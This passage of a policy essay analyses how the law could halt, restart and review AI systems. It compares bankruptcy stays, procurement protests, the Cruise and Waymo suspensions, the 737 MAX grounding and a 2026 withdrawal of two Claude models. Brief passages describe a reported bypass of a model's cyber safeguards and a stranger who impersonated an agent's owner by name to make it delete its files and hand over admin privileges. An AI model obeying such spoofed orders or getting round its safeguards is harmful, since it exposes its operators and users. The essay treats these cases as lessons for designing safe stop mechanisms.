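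### California's suspension of Cruise

A US regulator can also stop an AI system first and hold a hearing later. On the evening of October 2, 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The Cruise car braked to a stop, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, traveling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

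Cruise met state officials the next day. According to the order by the California Department of Motor Vehicles (2023), the video they saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention the second movement. The department learned of that movement from another agency and received the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for carrying passengers and for testing without a driver.

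The order suspending Cruise's driverless testing took effect immediately. Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing, but a request would not pause the suspension, which had no fixed end date. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department had given Cruise a list of steps for getting its permits back and would reinstate the permits only when satisfied that Cruise had completed the steps. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide and did not contest the order, so no court had to rule on it.

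The suspension was nevertheless close to what the Supreme Court allowed in *Hodel*. An official found a danger, under a regulation that required immediate suspension when necessary for public safety, and told the company what the finding was. The department also had video of the event, although it had to infer that the test vehicles might behave as the passenger vehicle had.

The order's weakness was that it came late, 22 days after the crash and 11 days after the department had the full video. In those 11 days, the payments agent would misdirect $4.4 million. Cruise's silence caused part of the earlier delay, and the department cited that silence as a separate reason for the suspension. An automatic suspension is meant to remove this kind of delay, but it would have to keep the official finding that made the Cruise order easy to defend.

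### Making an immediate halt easier to defend

The effect of a report could depend on its source. Halting a system when its own operator reports a fault raises little difficulty, because the operator supplied the facts and is the one who loses from the halt. A report from a certified monitor or an independent evaluator's reproducible test could also stop the system at once. A stranger's report could instead require an official to examine the evidence within an hour or so and halt the system if the documents support the allegation. This last case would be an order-based halt with a very short deadline rather than a true automatic suspension.

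The official needs the power to refuse. A clerk who checks only that a form is complete and signed does much the same job as the clerk in *Fuentes*, even if the form is longer and signed under penalty of perjury. The statute should also specify what the documents must show, so that the official has the kind of standard that the immigration rule lacked.

A legislature should also reserve the immediate halt for harm that a later refund can't fix. The Court has accepted financial emergencies, including threats to banks, as well as physical ones as grounds for acting before a hearing. But an operator that has set aside enough money to repay every misdirected payment has a good argument that the hearing can come first.

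Operators should know in advance what can trigger a halt. Cruise held permits under published regulations, while the payments agent may not need a permit. Requiring operators to register such agents would let the state publish the grounds for a halt and give each operator an address for urgent notices. Registration would not remove the operator's right to a hearing, since Barchi and Mallen also worked in licensed trades and still had that right.

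The operator must also learn exactly why its system has to stop. The export-control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 is a poor example. Perez notes that the government never published the directive, did not state its legal basis, and disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe systems, but it wanted a process "grounded in technical facts". An operator can do little to answer a bare accusation, but it can start checking immediately if it receives the disputed transaction numbers with the halt.

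The rule would be stronger still with prompt review (which H.R. 9917 provides for at least in part), compensation for mistaken halts, and a short check by an official before the halt. For the payments agent, if a stranger's report is true, waiting an hour while an official checks it costs nearly $17,000. A mistaken halt lasting seven hours would cost users more than that.

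## What stops, what keeps running, and how to stop safely

The payments agent consists of a model, a program, several servers and connections to banks. Different companies control these parts, and at any moment thousands of payments are partly complete. An operator ordered to "stop the system" would have to guess which parts to switch off, and in what order.

### What the bankruptcy stay leaves alone

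Congress dealt with a similar problem by writing a broad stay with a long list of exceptions. The text of § 362(b) on GovInfo lists 28, two of which apply only to cases filed before 1990. Some are very narrow, such as one from 2020 about the governing bodies of amateur sports, but several are useful to someone drafting an AI halt.

Criminal cases continue during a bankruptcy stay because the stay stops debt collection, and a prosecution is not debt collection. Without this exception, anyone facing trial could stop the case by filing for bankruptcy.

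Child custody, domestic violence and divorce cases also continue, though a court has to wait to divide property that belongs to the estate. The House drafters of the 1978 law gave divorce and custody as examples of cases that a judge should let go ahead because they may have nothing to do with the bankruptcy. Congress later exempted them, so nobody has to ask for permission now. The same approach would work for AI. If an operator would win relief nearly every time for some function, such as answering questions about past payments, the halt should not cover that function.

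Under the exception for police and regulatory power, a government body can still act against a bankrupt company, but it cannot enforce a money judgment. According to Congress's notes, the exception also does not cover cases that protect the government's own financial interest in the debtor's property. If the payments agent's operator went bankrupt, a regulator could still have the agent shut down, but would have to wait with the other creditors to collect a fine. An AI halt needs a similar exception, so that an operator cannot use the halt as an excuse to withhold refunds or refuse to answer investigators.

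The bankruptcy stay has an exception that lets banks, brokers and their trading partners enforce certain financial contracts, including swaps and the short-term loans known as repos. When the other side goes bankrupt, they may offset what each owes and take the collateral. Section 362(o) bars courts and agencies from staying these rights by order in the bankruptcy. The usual justification is that market prices move by the hour, so a firm that had to wait for a judge could lose enough to default on its own debts. The drawback is that financial firms avoid a wait that ordinary suppliers have to accept. But the danger is real, because interrupting linked transactions can spread losses.

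A smaller exception lets someone who holds the debtor's check present it to the bank and give formal notice if the bank refuses to pay. These steps preserve the holder's position without deciding who gets the money. When a payments agent is halted, it leaves many transactions that need similar treatment.

### How much of the system to halt

An automatic suspension could cover anything from one type of action to every copy of a model.

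| Scope of the halt | Example | Who loses service | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of action | Payments to accounts the agent has not paid before | Businesses with new suppliers | Faults in other payments |
| One customer's deployment | The agent as set up for one manufacturer | The manufacturer and its payees | The same fault at other customers |
| One model version | Every agent using last week's update | All operators that installed it | The same fault in older versions |
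| The model everywhere | Every product built on the model | All its users, including those with unrelated uses | Copies outside the developer's control |

Suppose 10% of the agent's payments go to new accounts, and all the misdirected money goes to those accounts. If the cost of a halt is proportional to the number of payments it stops, halting only the payments to new accounts costs $6,000 a day and prevents the entire $400,000 loss. When none of the money is recoverable, this narrow halt is worthwhile if the report has more than a 1.5% chance of being true, compared with 15% for halting the whole agent.

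However, the fault's location may still be unknown at 9:00. If only half the misdirected money goes to new accounts, the narrow halt still lets up to $200,000 a day be misdirected. Extending the halt to all other payments costs another $54,000 a day, which is worthwhile only if the report has more than a 27% chance of being true.

A very wide halt may also fail in court. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked what it called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued a second order with the same effect, and an appeals court held that the injunction covered only the first. Perez adds that rigs left the Gulf, deepwater permits fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went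 bankrupt.

California imposed a narrower halt on the driverless-car company Waymo in November 2026. On November 5, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the Department of Motor Vehicles found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. They could still drive on city streets.

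The restriction took effect on November 11 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, and it voluntarily stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over the same kind of mistake and resumed them later in the year, so an earlier fix had evidently not worked.

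The department barred freeways altogether, although most of the incidents involved construction zones. This makes sense, because a car that fails to recognize a construction zone cannot reliably stay out of one. The boundary of a partial halt has to depend on something that still works. Similarly, ordering the payments agent to stop making "misdirected payments" would be useless, since it cannot tell which ones they are. The order could instead bar payments to new accounts, which separate software can easily identify.

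A sensible default would be to halt only the reported type of action for the customer named in the report, or that customer's whole deployment if the type isn't given. An official could then decide whether to extend the halt, since it is seldom clear from one report whether the fault lies in a single customer's settings or in a model that hundreds of operators share.

### Six places to stop a running agent

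The model inside the payments agent requests a payment of, say, $500 into a certain account, and a separate program that holds the passwords and digital keys sends it. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt a system like this, but none of them stops everything.

| Where to interrupt | Who usually controls it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The developer | The program may carry out requests the model has already made |
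| Connections to banks and other services | The operator | The program may retry or find another route |
| The server running the program | The operator or a cloud company | Someone can start the program again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The developer | The program keeps running, with some requests already sent |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Existing processors keep working, because export controls govern who acquires them and not how they run |
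| The power supply | A utility or data center | Payments already sent go ahead, and the power cut may damage the logs |

None of these interruptions undoes what the agent has already done. It may have emailed suppliers to confirm payments that never reached them, or saved a wrong account number in a customer's records. Employees who take over could then send the next payment to that account.

Perez found no law in force that covers the servers, the processors or the power supply, and none that provides for halting a system in several places at once. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face revealed a seventh place where a system could be halted. OpenAI's agents had been communicating through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify, so cutting off that store would have interrupted them as a group.

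The best first step in stopping the payments agent is to revoke the keys it uses to connect to the banks. This stops the payments whatever the model produces, and leaves the program's records available for copying. If the operator is slow, the banks can refuse the keys themselves. All the keys must be revoked at once, because the program may try another route if one is refused. Agentic systems often lack a workable way to stop them, so the operator should rehearse revoking the keys before deploying the agent.

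The stop mechanism must also check who is using it. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. A halt that works through keys and connections outside the agent's control does not depend on the agent to recognize a genuine order.

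### When stopping is itself dangerous

The operator of a chemical plant cannot just cut the power, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive materials in check. An abrupt stop can set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Trained staff therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, with automatic controls, relief valves and physical containment as backup. Perez explains that under US workplace-safety law, a federal court that halts work posing an imminent danger must still let the company stop "in a safe and orderly manner".

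Aviation regulators make a similar allowance. The order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX took effect immediately, but planes already in the air could continue to their next planned landing.

Some systems also need one part to keep running so that the rest stays stopped. On the evening of July 5, 2013, a freight train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil was parked on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to stay pressurized. The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the town center, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

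Shutting down the engine was reasonable given the fire, but it also removed part of what was holding the train. Canadian regulators responded with rules on securing parked trains, including a ban on leaving a locomotive unattended on main track while it is attached to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

The payments agent could fail in a similar way. Suppose the bank releases each payment after a few hours unless a program on the operator's server finds it suspicious and renews the hold. If someone shuts down the server, the holds expire and the suspicious payments go out. The operator has to check that any safeguard works with the server off before relying on it during a halt.

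Driverless cars have shown that a cautious stop can cause trouble. On December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send the company a request to confirm that proceeding is safe. They handled 7,000 dark signals successfully, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But the company received more requests than it could handle, Smart Cities Dive reports. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars freezing mid-ride and standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

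Waiting for an answer may be safe for one car, but not for hundreds at once. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency responders after an earthquake or a fire.

The company's own shutdown that evening was more orderly. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. The company told Fortune (2025) that most rides in progress finished first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) said the company would give the cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively.

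Pulling over is not always safe either, as Cruise's 2023 crash showed. In other emergencies, a car should leave the area rather than stop or pull over. Under California's 2026 rules, local emergency officials can declare a temporary no-entry zone, and driverless cars already inside must drive out, according to Sierra Daily News. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* gives a two-minute limit for directing a fleet to leave or avoid the area.

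The EU AI Act does not define the "safe state" in which a high-risk system must be able to halt. It depends on the system and the situation, so developers and operators have to work it out beforehand.

### Keeping essential services going

Even an orderly halt can leave people without a service they need. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to keep a minimum service going when an AI system stops, enough to triage patients, authorize payments or maintain water supplies. Existing US continuity rules cover emergencies and recovery, but he found none that requires an organization to be able to deliver its service without AI. H.R. 9917 would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring companies to be able to switch to a backup system or an earlier version.

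For the payments agent, the minimum might be 1,000 payments a day, or 5% of the total. Employees would pick the most urgent, such as wages and medical supplies, and enter them by hand. If missing those payments causes half the harm of a halt, the fallback cuts the cost to users from $60,000 to $30,000 a day, not counting the extra labor. A good fallback therefore makes it reasonable to halt a system on weaker evidence. In this case, if none of the misdirected money can be recovered, a halt is worthwhile when the report has more than a 7.5% chance of being true, instead of 15%.

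Going back to an earlier version of the agent might be cheaper, but that version may have the same fault. The list of suppliers may also be wrong if the agent has been editing it. The operator needs a copy of the list from before the fault began, stored where the agent cannot change it.

### Stopping the payments agent at 9:00

Perez found no law that specifies the order of steps in a stop. A rule could require operators to write a procedure for their own systems and test it before deployment. The procedure for the payments agent might have five steps.

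1. Freeze new actions. When the report arrives at 9:00, the operator revokes the agent's keys at every bank and cancels its scheduled payments. Each minute of delay lets through about 14 payments worth $7,000, and if the report is true, nearly $280 of that goes to the wrong accounts.
2. Settle or hold the payments in progress. If the banks wait four hours before making a payment final, about 3,300 payments worth $1.7 million are pending. Separate software compares them with the stored list of suppliers. If the report is true, about 130 do not match, and the banks hold them until someone decides what to do. The others go ahead.
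3. Preserve the records. The operator copies the logs, the pending requests, the agent's settings and the model's version number to a place the agent cannot reach.
4. Switch to the fallback. Employees begin making urgent payments from the stored list, after checking which payments went through in step 2. The operator also tells its customers about the halt, because their accounting software might otherwise submit the same invoices again.
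5. Confirm the stop. The operator checks with each bank that the agent is no longer sending payments.

The freeze has to come before the copying, because a faulty agent left running while the records were copied would misdirect more than $8,000 if the copying took half an hour. The records also have to be copied before anyone shuts down a server, since a shutdown may destroy evidence that the operator or the filer will need when they argue about restarting the agent.

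If a misdirected payment is already final at 9:00, the halt comes too late, and the operator can only ask the receiving bank to return the money.

### Delaying the moment when a payment becomes final

Perez suggests that, for certain actions, the law should require a delay between an agent's instruction and any irreversible effect. For example, a bank would wait before settling a transfer so that the sender could still cancel it, or a computer system would keep deleted files recoverable for a time.

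Suppose the payments agent develops its fault at 3:00 a.m. and a report halts it at 9:00. By then it has misdirected $100,000, and the length of the hold determines how much of that is already final.

| Hold on each payment | Already final at 9:00 | Still possible to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $0 |
| 2 hours | $67,000 | $33,000 |
| 4 hours | $33,000 | $67,000 |
| 8 hours | $0 | $100,000 |

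The hold works best when the first report comes soon after the fault begins. If a supplier files it three days later, the agent has already misdirected $1.2 million, and a four-hour hold saves only $67,000. The hold is therefore much more useful when an automatic monitor files the report than when a slower filer does.

A hold also delays every correct payment, even on days when nothing is wrong. Perez would limit holds to actions whose potential harm justifies the delay, and make exceptions where waiting is dangerous. If all the errors are in payments to new accounts, only 2,000 payments a day have to wait, and urgent medical payments could be exempt once a person has checked the account number.

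With a hold in place, the first response to a report could also be milder. The filing could stop the banks from finalizing any more of the agent's payments while the agent keeps preparing new ones. If an official rejected the report at 1:00 p.m., the banks could release the waiting payments immediately, and users would have waited a few hours. If the official accepted it, the operator could cancel the wrong payments before the money left. A hold would not work for a driverless car, which has to brake or steer at once.

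## Getting the halt lifted: burdens, evidence and deadlines

Once the payments agent has stopped, its operator will want to know what it must show to restart the agent and how soon somebody will decide. Subsections (d) to (g) of § 362 set out both for creditors who want the stay lifted, although judges have added a step that isn't in the text.

### How a creditor gets relief from the stay

Suppose the roof of the bankrupt company's warehouse starts leaking and the bank fears that its collateral (the property securing its loan) is losing value. On March 1 the bank files a motion for relief from the stay. It needs one of the grounds in § 362(d). The two general ones are "cause" and a lack of equity in property that the debtor doesn't need for a reorganization. The others cover special situations:

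- If the debtor's business is essentially one building, a lender with a lien on it gets relief unless the debtor acts in time, generally within 90 days. The debtor must either file a realistic reorganization plan or start monthly interest payments.
- A lender on real estate gets relief if the bankruptcy was part of a scheme to delay, hinder or defraud creditors through repeated filings or unauthorized transfers.
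- From January 18, 2027, holders of payment stablecoins can get relief if the court finds that the issuer has reserves to share out among them. The court must use its "best efforts" to order the payouts within 14 days of the hearing.

Congress left "cause" for lifting the stay open-ended. The House report posted on CustomsMobile suggests that a judge might let a lawsuit finish in another court, or let a probate case continue when the debtor is only the executor of someone else's estate. The Senate drafters wanted the relief hearing to stay narrow. A company that thinks the bank overcharged it for years can say so, but the judge won't decide that claim at the hearing. A relief hearing for an AI system could likewise decide only whether the system may run, and leave who owes whom money for later.

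Section 362(g) makes the creditor prove only the debtor's lack of equity, but courts require more. *Beast of Burden* (Hale and Persson, 2019) explains that a creditor relying on another ground must first make a prima facie showing, meaning enough evidence to support its case if nobody answers it. A creditor claiming inadequate protection must show that the property is losing value or might. In *Sonnax* (1990), a federal appeals court said that a judge should refuse relief without a prima facie showing, even if the debtor offers no evidence. Scholl, a bankruptcy judge, had reached a similar conclusion in 1986.

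The bank would therefore have to bring, say, a surveyor's report on the roof before the company had to prove anything.

Section 362(e) limits how long this can take. The stay ends for the bank on March 31, 30 days after its request, unless the court holds a hearing and orders the stay to continue. At a preliminary hearing, the judge must continue it if the company has a reasonable likelihood of winning at the final hearing. The final hearing must finish within another 30 days, by April 30 at the latest, unless the parties agree to more time or the judge finds compelling circumstances. These deadlines apply to property of the estate. For individual debtors, another provision generally ends the stay 60 days after a request if the court has neither decided the request nor extended the time.

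The House drafters presented the 30-day limit as a new protection for secured creditors. If the court does not act within that time, the stay ends for that creditor. H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, has the opposite default, since the Secretary's silence counts as a refusal.

Some creditors can't wait even a few days. If the bank also had a lien on frozen fish in the warehouse and the freezers failed, it could ask that afternoon to sell the fish. Under § 362(f) (text on govinfo), the court must grant, with or without a hearing, whatever relief is necessary to prevent irreparable damage to the bank's interest that would occur before a hearing could be held.

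National figures on how often creditors file these motions and judges grant them are hard to find. It is therefore unclear whether the 30-day limit often ends a stay by itself or mostly works by making judges hold hearings on time.

### Filings that suspend public contracts

Government purchasing offers two closer comparisons, because there the filing restrains someone who wants to go ahead with a project. In the United States, a company that loses a bid for a federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal spending for Congress. If the company files soon enough, the contracting agency must suspend the contract until GAO decides, and GAO has 100 days to do so.

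An agency can override the stay that a bid protest places on its contract. Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, a senior agency official may let work proceed after finding in writing that this is in the best interests of the United States, or that urgent and compelling circumstances won't allow the agency to wait. The restrained party can therefore lift its own stay, though it is a public body and the protester can challenge the finding in the Court of Federal Claims. A halt on an AI agent would barely restrain a private operator that could lift it by signing a memo.

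GAO received 1,688 cases in fiscal year 2025, 6% fewer than the year before (GAO 2025). It decided every protest within the 100 days and held hearings in only three cases. GAO ruled on the merits of 380 protests and upheld 53 of them, or 14%. Its "effectiveness rate" was higher, at 52%, because it also counts protesters who got some relief when the contracting agency voluntarily corrected its decision.

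The gap between these two percentages shows why it would be hard to estimate how often incident reports are true. A regulator that counted only reports upheld at a hearing would miss every fault that an operator fixed without one. If it also counted every concession, it would include some false reports, because some operators would change a sound system just to end the halt sooner. GAO's figures can't be used to separate these motives because agencies don't have to explain why they took corrective action.

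One of GAO's cases also shows what can happen without a stay. The Air Force required bidders' satellite terminals to have a particular certification when they submitted their proposals, then chose a $180 million bid whose terminal didn't have it. A rival, ATP Gov, had bid $300 million for a certified one. ATP missed the deadline for getting a stay, which was five days after the Air Force explained its decision, so the winner started work. GAO upheld ATP's protest in December 2024. The Air Force accepted that GAO had the facts and the law right, but said that by then reopening the competition would cost too much and delay the equipment. An AI operator that keeps its system running during a dispute could make the same argument as more businesses come to depend on the system.

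In the United Kingdom, according to Chambers, a supplier that sues within a waiting period of eight working days stops the public authority from signing the contract. British lawyers call this an automatic suspension too, and it lasts until the court decides the claim or lifts the suspension.

Under the 2015 rules, judges applied the *American Cyanamid* test for interim injunctions. They considered whether there was a serious issue to try, whether money would adequately compensate whoever lost out in the meantime, and, if that didn't settle the matter, which course would cause less harm. A supplier that loses a contract mostly loses profits, which money can replace. Nobody appears to have published a count, but Capital Law's *Automatic suspensions* says that judges frequently lifted suspensions for this reason.

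The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, changed the test for lifting an automatic suspension. Irwin Mitchell's *A new era for automatic suspensions under the Procurement Act 2023?* lists what a judge must now consider: first the public interest, including lawful purchasing and avoiding delays to services; then suppliers' interests, including whether damages would be adequate; and then any other relevant factors.

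The first ruling under the new test concerned hospital car parks in Wales. Parkingeye, which already managed the car parks, sued after two health bodies chose another company on January 19, 2026. On May 1, the judge refused to lift the suspension. According to Squire Patton Boggs, an authority now needs clear evidence that lifting it would serve the public, and the authority's preference for the new contract isn't enough. Addleshaw Goddard reads the judgment to mean that the public interest will generally favor keeping the suspension, but one case can't show how often other judges will agree.

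The old British test suits a dispute between two companies but would work poorly for deciding whether to restart an AI system. The operator of the payments agent could promise to refund the supplier who filed the report, and the judge might never consider the other 799 payees who are missing money that day. Under the new test, the judge would also consider them and the businesses that lose the service. This ruling came 102 days after the award decision. That delay may be tolerable for a car park with an existing manager, but the only substitute for a halted payments agent may be employees entering a few urgent payments by hand.

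### How two Claude models came back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave officials a report describing a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

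On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

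The letter that Bloomberg published on June 16 cited two provisions as the legal basis for the order, although Perez describes that basis as unstated. One provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and the other covers exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of them unprecedented. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

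Anthropic mainly disputed the facts. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them. The company argued that if a bypass like this justified a recall, nobody could release a new model. But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem and could have avoided the order by fixing it or pausing access.

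Anthropic had no instructions for getting the models back. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that Commerce could have published the steps it required. Export-control decisions are also mostly exempt from the usual federal rules on agency procedure and judicial review, according to PolicyRisk's *§4821 Administrative Procedure*. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, so no court ruled on the order.

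The company negotiated instead, and its technical staff met officials almost daily in the first few days. It also tested the claim in Amazon's report. In one of the report's examples, Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that all eight other models the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5.

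Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique, and it succeeds in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both were extremely strong.

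Access returned in stages.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| June 12 | Both models go offline for everyone |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts approved users of Mythos 5, and Anthropic's foreign employees |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the approved users were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Commerce reserved the right to change the list at any time. When it lifted the controls, it cited Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company broke those promises or circumstances changed.

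Amazon's report didn't stop anything by itself. Officials read it, argued with the company and then issued an order, so the episode is weak evidence about automatic suspension. It is more useful to someone drafting the rules for relief. Anthropic got its models back by fixing a problem that it still considered minor, and a rule should let other operators do the same. An operator that had to admit the fault before restarting would worry about giving evidence to everyone who might sue it, and would spend longer arguing.

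It is harder to say what persuaded the government, because the new classifier, the test results and the promises all came at the same time, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had publicly asked for the restrictions to end. Even after the June 26 letter, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) found it unclear how Anthropic had met the original concerns. The next company in this position therefore can't tell from the case what it would have to prove. Perez still sees value in the staged return, and says current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect such returns.

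### The 737 MAX and proof of repair

The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's 737 MAX fly again under published conditions. It had grounded the plane in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. In both crashes, faulty readings from a single sensor led the flight-control software to push the plane's nose down. The agency published its proposed requirements in August 2020, invited comments, and lifted the grounding order on November 18.

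Before it could carry passengers again, each plane needed changes to its wiring and new software that compared the readings of two sensors. It also needed a sensor test and a test flight. Pilots needed new training, partly in a simulator. Even after the grounding was lifted, a plane couldn't return to service until its airline had done this work.

This approach works well when investigators know the cause. They could trace the crashes to a sensor and a piece of software, and engineers could check whether the redesign dealt with both. The operator of the payments agent may learn that a model chose the wrong account numbers but not why. It would then have to rely on results, for example by running the corrected agent on last week's 140,000 payments without sending money and comparing its choices with the suppliers' registered accounts.

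The MAX was also out of service for 20 months. A halt of that length would cost the payments agent's users about $37 million. After 346 deaths, few people would object to a slow and thorough review, but a rule for misdirected payments needs a faster one.

### Who should prove what

If the rules closely copied bankruptcy practice, the operator would have to make only an initial showing, and the filer, who can't see the logs, would then have to prove that the agent was faulty. A drafter has three other options.

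**The operator proves everything.** This rule puts the burden on the party with the evidence, and for the payments agent the proof can be simple. An official picks 200 of its latest payments at random from the banks' records, and the operator's staff compare each one with the invoice. A faulty agent will have made about eight mistakes in the sample, and a sound one will usually have made none. If an agent can pass with up to two mistakes, about 1% of faulty agents pass and about 0.1% of sound ones fail. At three minutes per payment, five employees could finish the check in two hours.

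The official has to choose the payments, since an operator could pick a flattering sample. The payments should also be recent. If the fault began at 8:00 this morning, a sample from all of last month would almost certainly miss it.

Other systems have no such test. Suppose a report alleges that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 10,000. The operator would need to check about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once, and somebody would have to judge each answer. If the operator always has the burden of proof, a halt like this could become permanent because nobody can prove the system safe.

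Requiring the filer to make a first showing at the hearing would protect the operator from having to disprove a bare accusation, but it would add little because the screen has already required the filer's invoice and bank record. Many filers also wouldn't attend a hearing over $500, and their absence shouldn't be enough to restart a faulty agent. It makes more sense to send the filer's documents to the operator with the notice of the halt, and to have the regulator oppose lifting the halt when it has reason to.

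The operator could bear the burden of proof at first, while the regulator knows almost nothing about the system. Once the operator has handed over its logs and completed the required tests, the regulator would have to show why the halt should continue. Similarly, after a preliminary hearing in bankruptcy, the court continues the stay only if the party defending it is reasonably likely to win at the final hearing.

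A proposal that War on the Rocks published after the June order goes further. The government would carry the burden throughout, and an order would lapse if the government missed a deadline. That is reasonable when the government has chosen to halt a model and has its own experts to test it. It would be unworkable for a suspension that starts with a supplier's report, because the regulator may never have heard of the payments agent when the suspension begins.

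The third option seems best, provided that the burden shifts to the regulator when the operator produces its evidence, not after a set number of days. Otherwise an operator with damaging logs could withhold them and wait. In the chatbot case, the operator would hand over its records and test results, and the regulator would then have to find examples of dangerous advice or let the system restart.

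Operators may also need evidence from the developer. If hundreds of businesses use the same payments agent, they may all have to wait for its developer to explain what changed in last week's update. A rule could require the developer to supply its test results and version history within a day. It could also let the developer seek relief for every operator of that version at once.

The standard of proof should depend on how much of the harm the victims can recover. If they can recover none of the money, the threshold for halting the payments agent is a 15% chance that the report is true, so the operator should have to show that the agent is at least 85% likely to be sound. Civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Under that standard, an agent with a 40% chance of being faulty would resume operating, and its payees would lose an average of $160,000 a day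 to save its users $60,000. If victims can recover 80% of the money, the threshold rises to 75%, and the usual civil standard would keep too many agents halted.

### What a deadline costs

At $60,000 a day, these time limits and halts would cost the payments agent's users very different amounts.

| Length of halt | Where the figure comes from | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | A possible deadline for a first decision | $120,000 |
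| 7 days | H.R. 9917, if both sides use all their time | $420,000 |
| 19 days | Fable 5's absence | $1.14 million |
| 30 days | The first limit in § 362(e) | $1.8 million |
| 100 days | The limit for a GAO decision | $6 million |

The 30 days a bankruptcy judge gets would be far too long here, but an official who has only two days will probably make more mistakes. In the earlier example, 140 agents passed the screen, of which 45 are faulty and 95 are sound. If none of the money is recoverable, waiting 28 more days for a perfect decision costs the users of the sound agents about $160 million.

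Each day a faulty agent runs costs a net $340,000, the payees' $400,000 loss minus the $60,000 benefit to users. If a new report stops a wrongly released agent after 10 days, the mistake costs $3.4 million. Wrongly releasing all 45 would cost $153 million, still less than the wait. If the agents ran for 40 days before anyone stopped them, the two-day deadline would be cheaper only if officials wrongly released fewer than 12 of the 45. The case for a short deadline thus depends on somebody watching the agents after they restart.

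If the official misses the deadline, the halt should lapse automatically only for operators that have submitted their evidence and passed whatever test the rule requires. Under the bankruptcy rule, the halt would simply end. If that happened to all 140 agents before anyone had examined them, payees would lose $18 million a day and users would save $8.4 million. Among agents that have passed the 200-payment test, however, only about 0.6% are faulty, and keeping them halted makes no sense.

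Even two days may be too long for some payments, such as those for a clinic's dialysis supplies or a small firm's payroll. An equivalent of § 362(f) would let the operator ask an on-call official to release those payments within the hour, once a person had checked the account numbers, while the agent stayed off.

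## Conditions for running while the review goes on

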